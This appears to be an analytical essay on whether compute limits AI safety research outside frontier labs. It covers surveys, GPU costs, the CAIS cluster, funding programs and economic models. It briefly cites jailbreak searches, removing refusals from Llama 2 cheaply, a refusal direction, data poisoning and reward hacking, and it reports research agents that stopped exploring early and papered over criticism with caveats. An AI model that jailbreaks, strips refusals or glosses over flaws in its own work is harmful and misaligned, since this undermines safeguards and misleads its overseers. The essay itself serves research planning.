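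Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics in April 2024, recruiting through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups. They got answers from 50 people at 35 institutions in several countries, about 60% of them PhD students. The sample is small, and the survey probably attracted people who were unhappy with their hardware, but its questions were more precise than those of the earlier surveys. The team asked which GPUs researchers could use for a single experiment and for how long.

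Respondents typically reported one to eight GPUs for days at a time, or for weeks in better-equipped groups. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. Some waited two to three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines. Resources varied widely between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop RTX 3090s in a single computer, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s.

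Most respondents couldn't solve the problem by renting compute, because 85% had no budget for cloud computing. For these researchers, an experiment's rental price matters less than the time it spends in a queue. A student may wait three days to run an experiment that would cost $5 on rented hardware.

The table gives the team's measured training times, in days, for reproducing Pythia models of different sizes on four processors with the best settings the researchers found.

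| Model size | Four RTX 3090s | Four A6000s | Four A100s | Four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 410 million | 35 | 26 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 40 | 18 | 8 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 150 | 71 | 31 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 819 | 170 | 69 |

A group that can reserve four A100s for a few weeks can pretrain a model with a billion parameters, but not one with 2.8 billion. Only 17% of respondents did any pretraining, all on models below a billion parameters, while 70% to 80% used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones. The safety results that needed only modest compute can be produced on hardware academics already have. For example, Askin and colleagues' 468 fine-tuning runs on emergent misalignment would take at most about six days on four H100-class processors.

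Some universities have much more hardware in total. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI has had a cluster of 40 H100s since autumn 2024, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*. *DSAI Cluster*, from Advanced Research Computing at Hopkins, lists 312 GPUs at Johns Hopkins University, including 120 A100s and 128 H100s of two types. Many researchers share these machines, so the totals are a poor guide to what one student can reserve for a month.

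The surveys paid little attention to access to models. CSET asked its respondents about compute, data and researchers, but some raised access in their comments, and one asked the government for "open source and pre-trained GPT3 and DALL-E". Lee and colleagues point out that many researchers have only enough compute to fine-tune, which requires published weights. Because so many safety experiments depend on weights, fine-tuning services and terms of use, a survey of safety researchers would need to ask about these as well as GPUs.

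### How the refusal-direction paper came about

A new researcher may need a mentor, a salary and somewhere to run experiments, though surveys treat "talent" as a single input. Arditi, for example, had no institution, so the project behind his and his colleagues' paper on refusal also gave him a research group to work with. The paper found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal.

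The work began in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs people who want to enter the field with experienced researchers. It continued in MATS, a more intensive mentoring program, where Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind supervised it. Small grants supported the researchers, and an academic lent them hardware.

Finding the direction probably costs less than $5 in processor time, even in a 70-billion-parameter model. The models were public, and other researchers had already published the technique. Many groups could have paid for this experiment, so the scarcer inputs were probably a good question, time to work on it and a supervisor who could tell which results deserved a closer look.

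The borrowed hardware still mattered, because a 72-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on a student's desktop card and testing 13 models made the claim much more convincing than testing one would have. But the team needed only a loan from one academic, not a national computing program.

A single success can't show how well mentoring programs work. They select promising applicants, some of whom would have done good research anyway, and failed projects from the same program would be much harder to find. The case does show that the supply of skilled people outside the frontier developers partly depends on those companies, since Nanda worked at one. Barring company employees from such programs would make the results more independent but remove some of the best mentors.

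Mentoring programs now often provide compute directly. MATS has advertised a budget of about $12,000 per fellow, and Anthropic's 2025 call for fellows offered about $15,000 a month for compute and other research costs. At $1.94 an hour, $12,000 pays for about 6,200 A100-hours, more than five times the highest estimate for all of Askin and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, excluding grading. It wouldn't pay for one full pretraining run in Tice and colleagues' study of stories about AI (about $78,000), but it would cover their cheaper method of adding the documents only at the end (about $8,000). A fellow with this kind of budget is more likely to run out of time than GPU-hours, unless the project requires pretraining or a lot of reinforcement learning.

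### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The largest documented example of donated compute for safety research is a cluster run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that also supplied machines for the 2023 jailbreak study. *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 32 machines with eight A100 GPUs each, or 256 GPUs in total. Johns Hopkins has about as many for the whole university. Running the whole CAIS cluster, which launched in February 2023, for a year gives 2.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $4.4 million at the late-2026 list price.

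Published figures for the cluster's output differ mainly because they come from different dates. The first row of the table comes from *AISN #28* (2023) and the second from *AISN #45* (2024), both annual reviews in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

| Date | Users since launch | Papers since launch | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | about 200, on 63 projects | 32 | not given |
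| December 2024 | about 350 | 109 | over 4,000 |

According to the 2024 review, the cluster also supported 77 new papers that year, which matches the increase from 32 to 109. Citations average about 37 per paper, but a few famous papers probably account for many of them, since the list includes Zou and colleagues' jailbreak study.

Neither review gives the number of GPU-hours used per paper, but the size of the cluster sets an upper limit. If it had 256 A100s throughout, it could have provided about 4 million GPU-hours between its launch and December 2024, or about 38,000 for each of the 109 papers. Some processors must have stood idle and some projects hadn't finished, but if a third of that time went into the published papers, they would average more than 10,000 A100-hours each, which is in the high cost band. The cluster may therefore have supported work that most university groups couldn't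 have afforded, though a few very large projects could account for most of the use.

Some of its best-known papers needed far less than that. The main searches in the jailbreak study would take roughly 1,000 A100-hours, or about $2,000. The Center for AI Safety's page on the cluster also lists a study showing that a few hundred dollars is enough to get Llama 2's refusal rate on harmful instructions below 1%. The researchers could have done that study's central experiment without free compute, though it may have saved them a grant application or let them try more settings.

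### What would have happened without the grant

A count of papers shows that people used the cluster, but not what they would have done without it. A professor without access might have used a university cluster, rented GPUs, chosen a smaller model or switched to another safety project. The donation accounts only for the difference between that outcome and the actual paper.

In the Center for AI Safety's 2023 user survey, 70% of the laboratories that responded said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without the center's free compute cluster, and the other 30% said the cluster had significantly accelerated their progress. The review doesn't give the number of laboratories that responded. They also had a reason to answer generously, because they might have wanted to keep their access. The phrase "in its current scope" covers both projects that would never have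 started without the cluster and projects that would have tested three models instead of five.

Despite these weaknesses, the answers are consistent with CSET's finding that researchers often revise projects to fit the compute they have. The answers also suggest that the cluster made many projects larger or faster, but they don't show how much less the field would have learned from smaller versions.

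A program with more good applicants than places could better measure the effect of donated compute by comparing the applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Two years later, it could check what each group had published and how much compute each had used. If the rejected group did similar work with less compute, the donation added little. If the rejected applicants moved to questions that needed less compute, counting papers would miss the loss, so evaluators would have to compare the original proposals with the eventual papers.

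### Rules for using the cluster

The cluster's rules affect which research can be done on it. According to the Center for AI Safety's documentation, staff must approve each project before users can work on it. A project's leader can initially add up to four collaborators. Access lasts until one of the next two review points, which fall in February, June and October, just after the deadlines of the main machine-learning conferences. Users must report their progress at each review. When deciding whether to renew access, staff consider the strength of the proposal and the team's earlier output on the cluster.

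Full projects have no cap on GPUs or GPU-hours. However, a job normally stops after 48 hours, and the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. Staff can make exceptions. These rules are sensible for a busy shared machine, but they favor fine-tuning and model analysis over pretraining. At 40% of peak speed, the usual assumption, one training run from O'Brien and colleagues' study of filtered data would occupy all 256 of the cluster's A100s for about eleven days. The cluster would be large for a university, but it could complete only a few such runs a year without shutting out its other users.

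Frequent reviews also reward projects that produce a paper within a few months. A team that spends its first year building software or finding out that an idea doesn't work may have little to show at renewal. The staff can take this into account, but a count of outputs would make the project look like a failure.

### The rule against capabilities work

The Center for AI Safety doesn't allow its cluster to be used for research that improves general capabilities, including research that "improves safety as a consequence of improving general capabilities". It defines general capabilities by examples such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. Users who run unapproved projects can lose their access temporarily or permanently.

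The rule is meant to stop researchers from describing ordinary work as safety work to get free processors, since compute is useful for almost any kind of AI research. A better model is often safer in some respects because it makes fewer mistakes, so without the second half of the rule, nearly any improvement could qualify.

The Center's own research shows why the line is hard to apply. *Safetywashing*, a paper described in the Center for AI Safety's 2024 review, argues that scores on most language-model benchmarks, even safety benchmarks, correlate strongly with general capabilities and training compute. If so, a better score on a safety benchmark often reflects a more capable model, and a reviewer can't tell from a benchmark's name whether a project qualifies.

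Honesty research is hard to classify as safety or general capability. The Center lists a method that can make models more truthful among its 2023 results. A more truthful model will probably also answer more ordinary questions correctly, which is one of the Center's examples of general capability. The method counts as safety research if it makes the model report what it already represents as true, but not if it only makes the model better at finding the answer. Researchers may not know which it does until they have run the experiment.

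The cluster also supported the study that discovered the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" fails to learn that "B is A". The finding is useful for understanding how models generalize, but fixing the problem would make models better at ordinary reasoning. The cluster's output, as the Center for AI Safety (2024) counts it, also includes papers on editing facts in Mamba, a language model with an unusual design, and on editing concepts in image generators. These methods could help remove dangerous knowledge or help a company update a product. The output count therefore depends on a fairly broad definition of safety.

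In other areas, the rule is easier to apply. A defense against jailbreaks can make a model harder to misuse without improving its reasoning, and a probe can detect deception without changing the model. The documentation lists adversarial robustness and transparency as the kinds of language model work the Center most wants to support. The program is meant to relieve a compute shortage, but many experiments in these two areas need little compute. The rule is harder to apply to reinforcement learning and pretraining, where outside groups lack compute most. A team studying reward hacking, for example, may have to train a model to become better at programming before it can observe the problem.

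A funder could reduce the difficulty by judging what a project adds to public knowledge instead of what happens to the model during the experiment. Teaching a 7-billion-parameter model to code in a safety study won't advance the frontier, because developers already have much better models, but a new training method that makes such learning faster might. Reviewers would still have to predict the results, but they could allow ordinary training as part of an experiment and exclude projects whose main product is a better training method.

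### Who gets access

The people most in need of donated compute don't necessarily get it. The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* says that applications are closed and, because capacity is limited, primarily for professors. By September 2025, the cluster was accepting new outside users only if they had a grant for AI safety research from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. The documentation does allow early-career researchers and people in training programs limited access to a smaller set of machines.

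Selecting professors and grant holders is an easy way to find competent users, and it gives staff fewer proposals to read. But the Center for AI Safety's list of supported researchers includes faculty at Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge and ETH Zurich, who are more likely than most to have other ways to get compute. An independent researcher in Arditi's position would have to find a professor willing to add them to a project.

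Gelles and colleagues warned about this problem. Heavy users are the most eager for more compute and the best prepared to use it, so a program that offers compute to everyone may increase the gap between them and light users. Giving more compute to people who know how to run large experiments makes sense if the aim is to answer questions that require a lot of compute, but a program meant to widen participation could spend its whole budget this way without doing so.

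### Public and philanthropic programs

Newer programs often combine compute with money. In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety, along with access to the Center's cluster. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private funders. The project offered grants of up to £1 million and cloud-computing credits from Amazon. A £1 million grant can pay for several researchers or a substantial pretraining study, so the support can be matched to what the research question needs.

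Combined support also fits what researchers say they want. When CSET asked which government resources would be useful, allowing more than one answer, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 chose compute, 238 chose data and 148 chose technical staff. The preference for grants isn't surprising, since money can buy any of the others. In their comments, some respondents doubted that the government could predict what researchers would need or keep its machines up to date. One said that moving to a new computing system would require technical staff, because AI hardware and software weren't standardized enough.

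The United States has started with a broader program. When Gelles and colleagues wrote, the National AI Research Resource was still a proposal with a suggested budget of $2.25 billion. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024 that relies heavily on contributions from companies and other government agencies. Nvidia pledged hardware access and software worth $30 million, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The pilot serves many fields of AI research, so only part of its total budget is available for safety.

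Like any grant of compute, these contributions don't give safety researchers the weights of private models or reopen a fine-tuning service that has closed.

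## What a record of cheap successes can prove

Zou and colleagues' main jailbreak searches used about $2,000 of processor time, and finding a model's refusal direction probably takes less than $5. A simple argument from these figures is that important safety results have been cheap, so compute can't be what limits outside research, and funders should spend their money on something else.

The first half of the argument is true, and it rules out the view that outside groups can't contribute without a large cluster. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a list of published results doesn't show how many important questions were too expensive for outsiders to try, or what the same researchers would have found with more compute.

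### Questions that leave no paper

Suppose a field has 100 important questions and outside groups can spend at most $5,000 on each. Whether that budget is enough to answer 90 of the questions or only 20, the published record would look the same for years. It would be a series of important results that each cost $5,000 or less.

Failed attempts are usually missing from the record too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a company can submit many AI-written papers to a conference and announce only the ones that get in. Human teams can't produce papers as cheaply, but they have the same reason to report only what worked.

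Some questions worth asking were expensive to answer. Souly and colleagues' data-poisoning study would cost an estimated $1.1 million, and Bucknall and Trager interviewed researchers who had dropped projects for lack of access. This proves that some worthwhile studies are missing from the record of low-compute successes, but not how many.

Frontier developers offer a partial check, because they can afford experiments that universities can't. About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the true share may be higher. The company also said that safety research usually takes less compute than training frontier models, which makes the share a poor measure of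 its overall effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

This is some evidence that a lot of safety work needs little compute, even when the researchers could use more. It isn't strong evidence, because safety teams inside a company compete with capability teams for the same processors. And 6% of a frontier developer's research compute is probably still far more than any university group has.

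### The value of one more GPU

A funder needs to know what additional compute would produce, which can be very different from what compute has produced on average. A simple model shows how far apart the two can be. Let K be a group's compute and L its skilled labor, and let its research output be

Y = 2KL / (K + L)

With one unit of each, output is 1. The table keeps labor at 1 and varies compute.

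| Compute (K) | Output (Y) | Compute used per unit of output | Gain from doubling compute | Gain from doubling labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 83% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.50 | 5% | 83% |

Doubling compute from 0.1 to 0.2 raises output from 0.18 to 0.33 (first row), but doubling it from 10 to 20 raises output only from 1.82 to 1.90 (last row). With one unit of labor, output stays below 2 however much compute the group adds.

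A group in any of the three rows could publish an important result that took little compute, since projects vary around the average. The group with the worst shortage uses the least compute per unit of output, because its researchers have so little to work with. Under this model, we should therefore expect results that took little compute when compute is the bottleneck, but we would also see them if the best questions happened to need little compute.

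### How well people and compute replace each other

The model builds in an assumption about how easily a group can make up for a shortage of compute with more labor. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one largely makes up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back the whole project. The formula above is the case σ = 0.5 of a more general one:

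Y = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ = 2, doubling compute raises output by 21% when K is 0.1, 46% when K is 1 and 73% when K is 10. This reverses the order in the table, because a group with a lot of compute now gets most of its output from compute. A funder who wanted the largest percentage gain would give compute to the groups with the least of it if σ were 0.5, and to those with the most if σ were 2.

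Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research to learn whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without extra hardware. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They inferred σ from how companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its compute per employee by σ percent.

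They got two opposite answers:

- When they counted compute in the ordinary way, σ was 2.58, so compute and labor were strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had bought a lot more of it per employee.
- When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to frontier size, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments. Frontier models had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages.

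Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong as a result. They call their robustness checks qualitatively similar to the main results, but one check, which calculates compute prices differently, lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That changes the result from substitutes to complements, although 0.89 is not significantly different from 1, the dividing line between them.

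Later work hasn't resolved the disagreement. The evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck is still mixed, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and the answer seems to depend on whether experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks in AI research are complements and leaves the role of experimental compute to future research.

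Even a good estimate for these companies might not apply to outside safety research. The method works only if an organization can choose the cheapest mix of staff and processors. A company can do this, but a professor usually can't spend a student's stipend on GPU time, and few academics have a budget for cloud computing. Companies also have far more compute per researcher than universities, and σ may differ between those two levels.

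The right value of σ probably also varies across safety questions. Searching for a jailbreak suffix on a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't require experiments of frontier size, but testing whether larger models are harder to poison does, and clever design can't fully replace those larger runs.

### Frontier models, people or access

Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety research needs frontier models. It reasoned that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only with large models, and that researchers have to see how risks and methods change as models grow. It also expected that if large models turned out to be dangerous, convincing evidence of this would have to come from experiments on them.

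Some later results support this argument. Insecure code caused consistent emergent misalignment only in the two largest open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, and Rathi and Radford's filtering worked better as models grew. Anthropic had an interest in the conclusion because it was building frontier models, but the argument may still be right. However, the argument is mainly about base-model compute, and a safety team with access to a developer's large model may need little study compute of its own.

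Others think that people and ideas are scarcer than compute. In a normal market, a group can rent a processor within the hour, while a new researcher may need years to learn which questions are worth asking. Most respondents to the CSET survey would have spent extra money on staff first. Compute also gets cheaper relative to wages, so an experiment of fixed size costs less each year. But the price rises if the experiment has to keep up with the frontier, as it did in Whitfill and Wu's second calculation.

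The case for access is easiest to see in the model. Suppose access multiplies the whole formula:

Y = a × 2KL / (K + L)

Here a is between 0 and 1 and depends on the question. It is 1 for a study of an open model, where better access adds nothing, and 0 for most outsiders studying Claude's production training environments, where doubling compute or staff adds nothing. Kirgis and colleagues lacked the access they needed in their work on AI agents as researchers. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the abilities of Fable 5, the version it sells, on frontier AI research.

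All three positions can be right about different questions, so the disagreement is largely about which questions matter most. If small open models already show the important problems, money is probably best spent on people who can study them. If the worst problems will appear first in frontier systems, outside researchers need access to those systems, and some will also need compute for studies that require training their own models.

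### AI agents as research staff

Compute and labor are getting harder to separate because AI agents can now do part of a researcher's job. Whitfill and Wu's model treats total labor as the human staff plus the number of AI researchers that the available compute can run. Counting agents as labor also changes the results of the simple model. Suppose a unit of compute can run either experiments or agents that do as much work as one unit of human labor. A group with one unit of human labor and 10 of compute does best by using 5.5 units of compute for experiments and 4.5 for agents. Its output is then 5.5, compared with 1.82 without agents, and doubling its compute raises output by 91% instead of 5%.

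If agents could replace researchers, a shortage of people would become a shortage of compute. Two studies from the summer of 2026, both relying mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, suggest that agents can do this on some problems but not on others.

The more optimistic one comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They start from the view that human researcher time is the bottleneck in fixing known failures, and gave the work to agents. The ten failures included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The target models were open ones with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the work went as follows:

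1. Four agents wrote a survey of the research literature.
2. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results and submitted the code to a monitor for approval.
3. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had fallen significantly.
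5. The agents posted their results to a shared forum and tried again.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore get 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method got zero overall if it failed to improve on even one benchmark.

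The agents found methods that significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for reducing seven of the failures from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting new runs from a human idea didn't improve the results.

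The comparison favors the agents because they could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers could not revise an idea after submitting it. Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upward. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the test of general abilities. That may reflect the difficulty of getting a method right the first time more than the quality of the ideas.

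The agents' work was cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960. Their 150 training runs of 30 minutes each would take 75 GPU-hours, or roughly $300 at the H100 list price. Scoring the models and running the initial survey would add to this. One researcher's idea cost up to $1,200. Repeating a successful experiment can take far less work than finding it. The winning method takes half an hour to run on one GPU, but the search for it used about 150 times as much GPU time.

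Most of this was possible with open models and a commercial version of Claude. But the study counts as mixed because one experiment used an early version of Opus 4.8 that no outsider has access to. In that experiment, a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained the early version. After about 60 hours, it scored 65% on the team's alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

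Kirgis and colleagues gave agents harder tasks. They obtained the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers, had agents work on each for six days, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about describing and controlling language models' personas. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had $3,000 for model fees, plus GPU credits.

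The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing broken GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed the graders, but the problem was their judgment. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When automated reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking it.

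More compute wouldn't have solved this. The agents spent only about $1,000 and $1,200 of their $3,000 fee budgets and stopped with papers that their own reviewing program had rejected. When the team repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent its full budget in just over two days and failed in similar ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Some of the team's core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team plans to repeat the test with stronger models.

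The outcomes most likely differed because the first group of agents had a score to improve and the second did not. An earlier Anthropic demonstration fits this explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents recovered 97% of a performance gap on a safety problem, in work that took a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The article calls the project open-ended, but Kirgis and colleagues list what appears to be the same project among tasks with an automatic score.

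For now, then, compute can supply research labor for problems that somebody has already learned to measure. That makes extra compute more valuable to a small group with a good benchmark. It also makes people who can turn a vague worry into a good test more important, since agents have nothing to work on until that test exists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues similarly that, in AI research generally, each further unit of compute for running agents is worth less if that compute grows faster than the human staff.

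This could change as agents improve. OpenAI expects that compute may limit its research more as other bottlenecks ease. Safety research could also need more compute for each attempt. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so a single test could require many long runs. Their method of trying 150 ideas would then take more than modest compute.

### Safety's share of frontier compute

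A related question is how much of its own compute a frontier developer should give to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The starting shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of losing control of AI, and the pace of learning depends on the safety share s:

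y(s) = ½ + ½√(s / 5%)

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% raises y from 1 to 1.21, so twice the compute produces about a fifth more learning.

That result follows almost entirely from assumptions, including the 5%, which Gan labels as one. The 5% is a share of all compute, so it can't be checked directly against Anthropic's 6% of research compute. In the model, safety gets 5 of the 55 points that go to research, or about 9%. Gan also assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns from watching the models it has released. The gain from doubling safety's share would be 41% if all safety learning needed dedicated compute, and 4% if only a tenth did.

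The model's main result has the same limits. In the scenario, an unrestricted company has a 75% chance of catastrophe, a number Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Moving compute from customers to safety research, most of it early on, lowers the risk to 51%. That result depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan set so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk to 40%, a figure also based on the group's judgment. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), acknowledges that nobody has measured this productivity.

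The larger problem for outside research is that the model leaves out staff. Learning in the model depends only on the share of compute, so it can't show whether a safety team would benefit more from processors or from people. The model is useful for comparing who should give up compute once a regulator has decided that safety needs more. Better data may become available, since Anthropic has said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will let outside evaluators monitor how it allocates compute.

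### Studies that could settle the question

The most direct test of whether compute limits outside research would be a lottery. A funder would first remove weak applications, then draw lots among the rest. One group would get compute, another would get the same value in cash, and a third would get nothing. A developer could add a fourth group by offering access to a private model. After two or three years, experts would judge each team's work without knowing which group it was in. If the cash group did as well as the compute group and spent its money on salaries, compute would not have been the bottleneck.

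The difficulty is finding enough applicants. Suppose 30% of teams without a grant produce an important result, and compute raises this to 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55] / 0.15² ≈ 160 teams

Three groups would need 480 teams in total. Schmidt Sciences' program had 27 projects, so several funders would have to run the lottery together. If compute doubled the success rate from 30% to 60%, about 40 teams per group would be enough.

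Comparing narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones is easier to arrange than a lottery, because funders don't have to change how they choose. But it uses only the applicants near the cut-off, so it needs even more applications, and its results don't cover the strongest teams. It still measures what a slightly larger program would achieve, which is often what a funder needs to know.

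Neither method would find questions that researchers never proposed because they assumed they couldn't afford them, but a register of abandoned projects could find some. Before telling participants their compute budgets, mentoring programs such as MATS could ask each of them to list the projects they would like to do, and later record which ones they dropped and why. Participants may blame a lack of compute when an idea simply didn't work, so an engineer should independently estimate what each project would have cost. Even a few hundred entries would give a rough idea of how many good questions outside groups can't afford to study.

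Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure how well labor and compute can replace each other. AI agents would make such trials much cheaper, because researchers can run the same agent on the same question many times with different amounts of compute, which they can't do with a human team. Researchers would need to be cautious in applying the results to people, because a good human researcher with a rejected paper and most of the budget left would probably have kept working.
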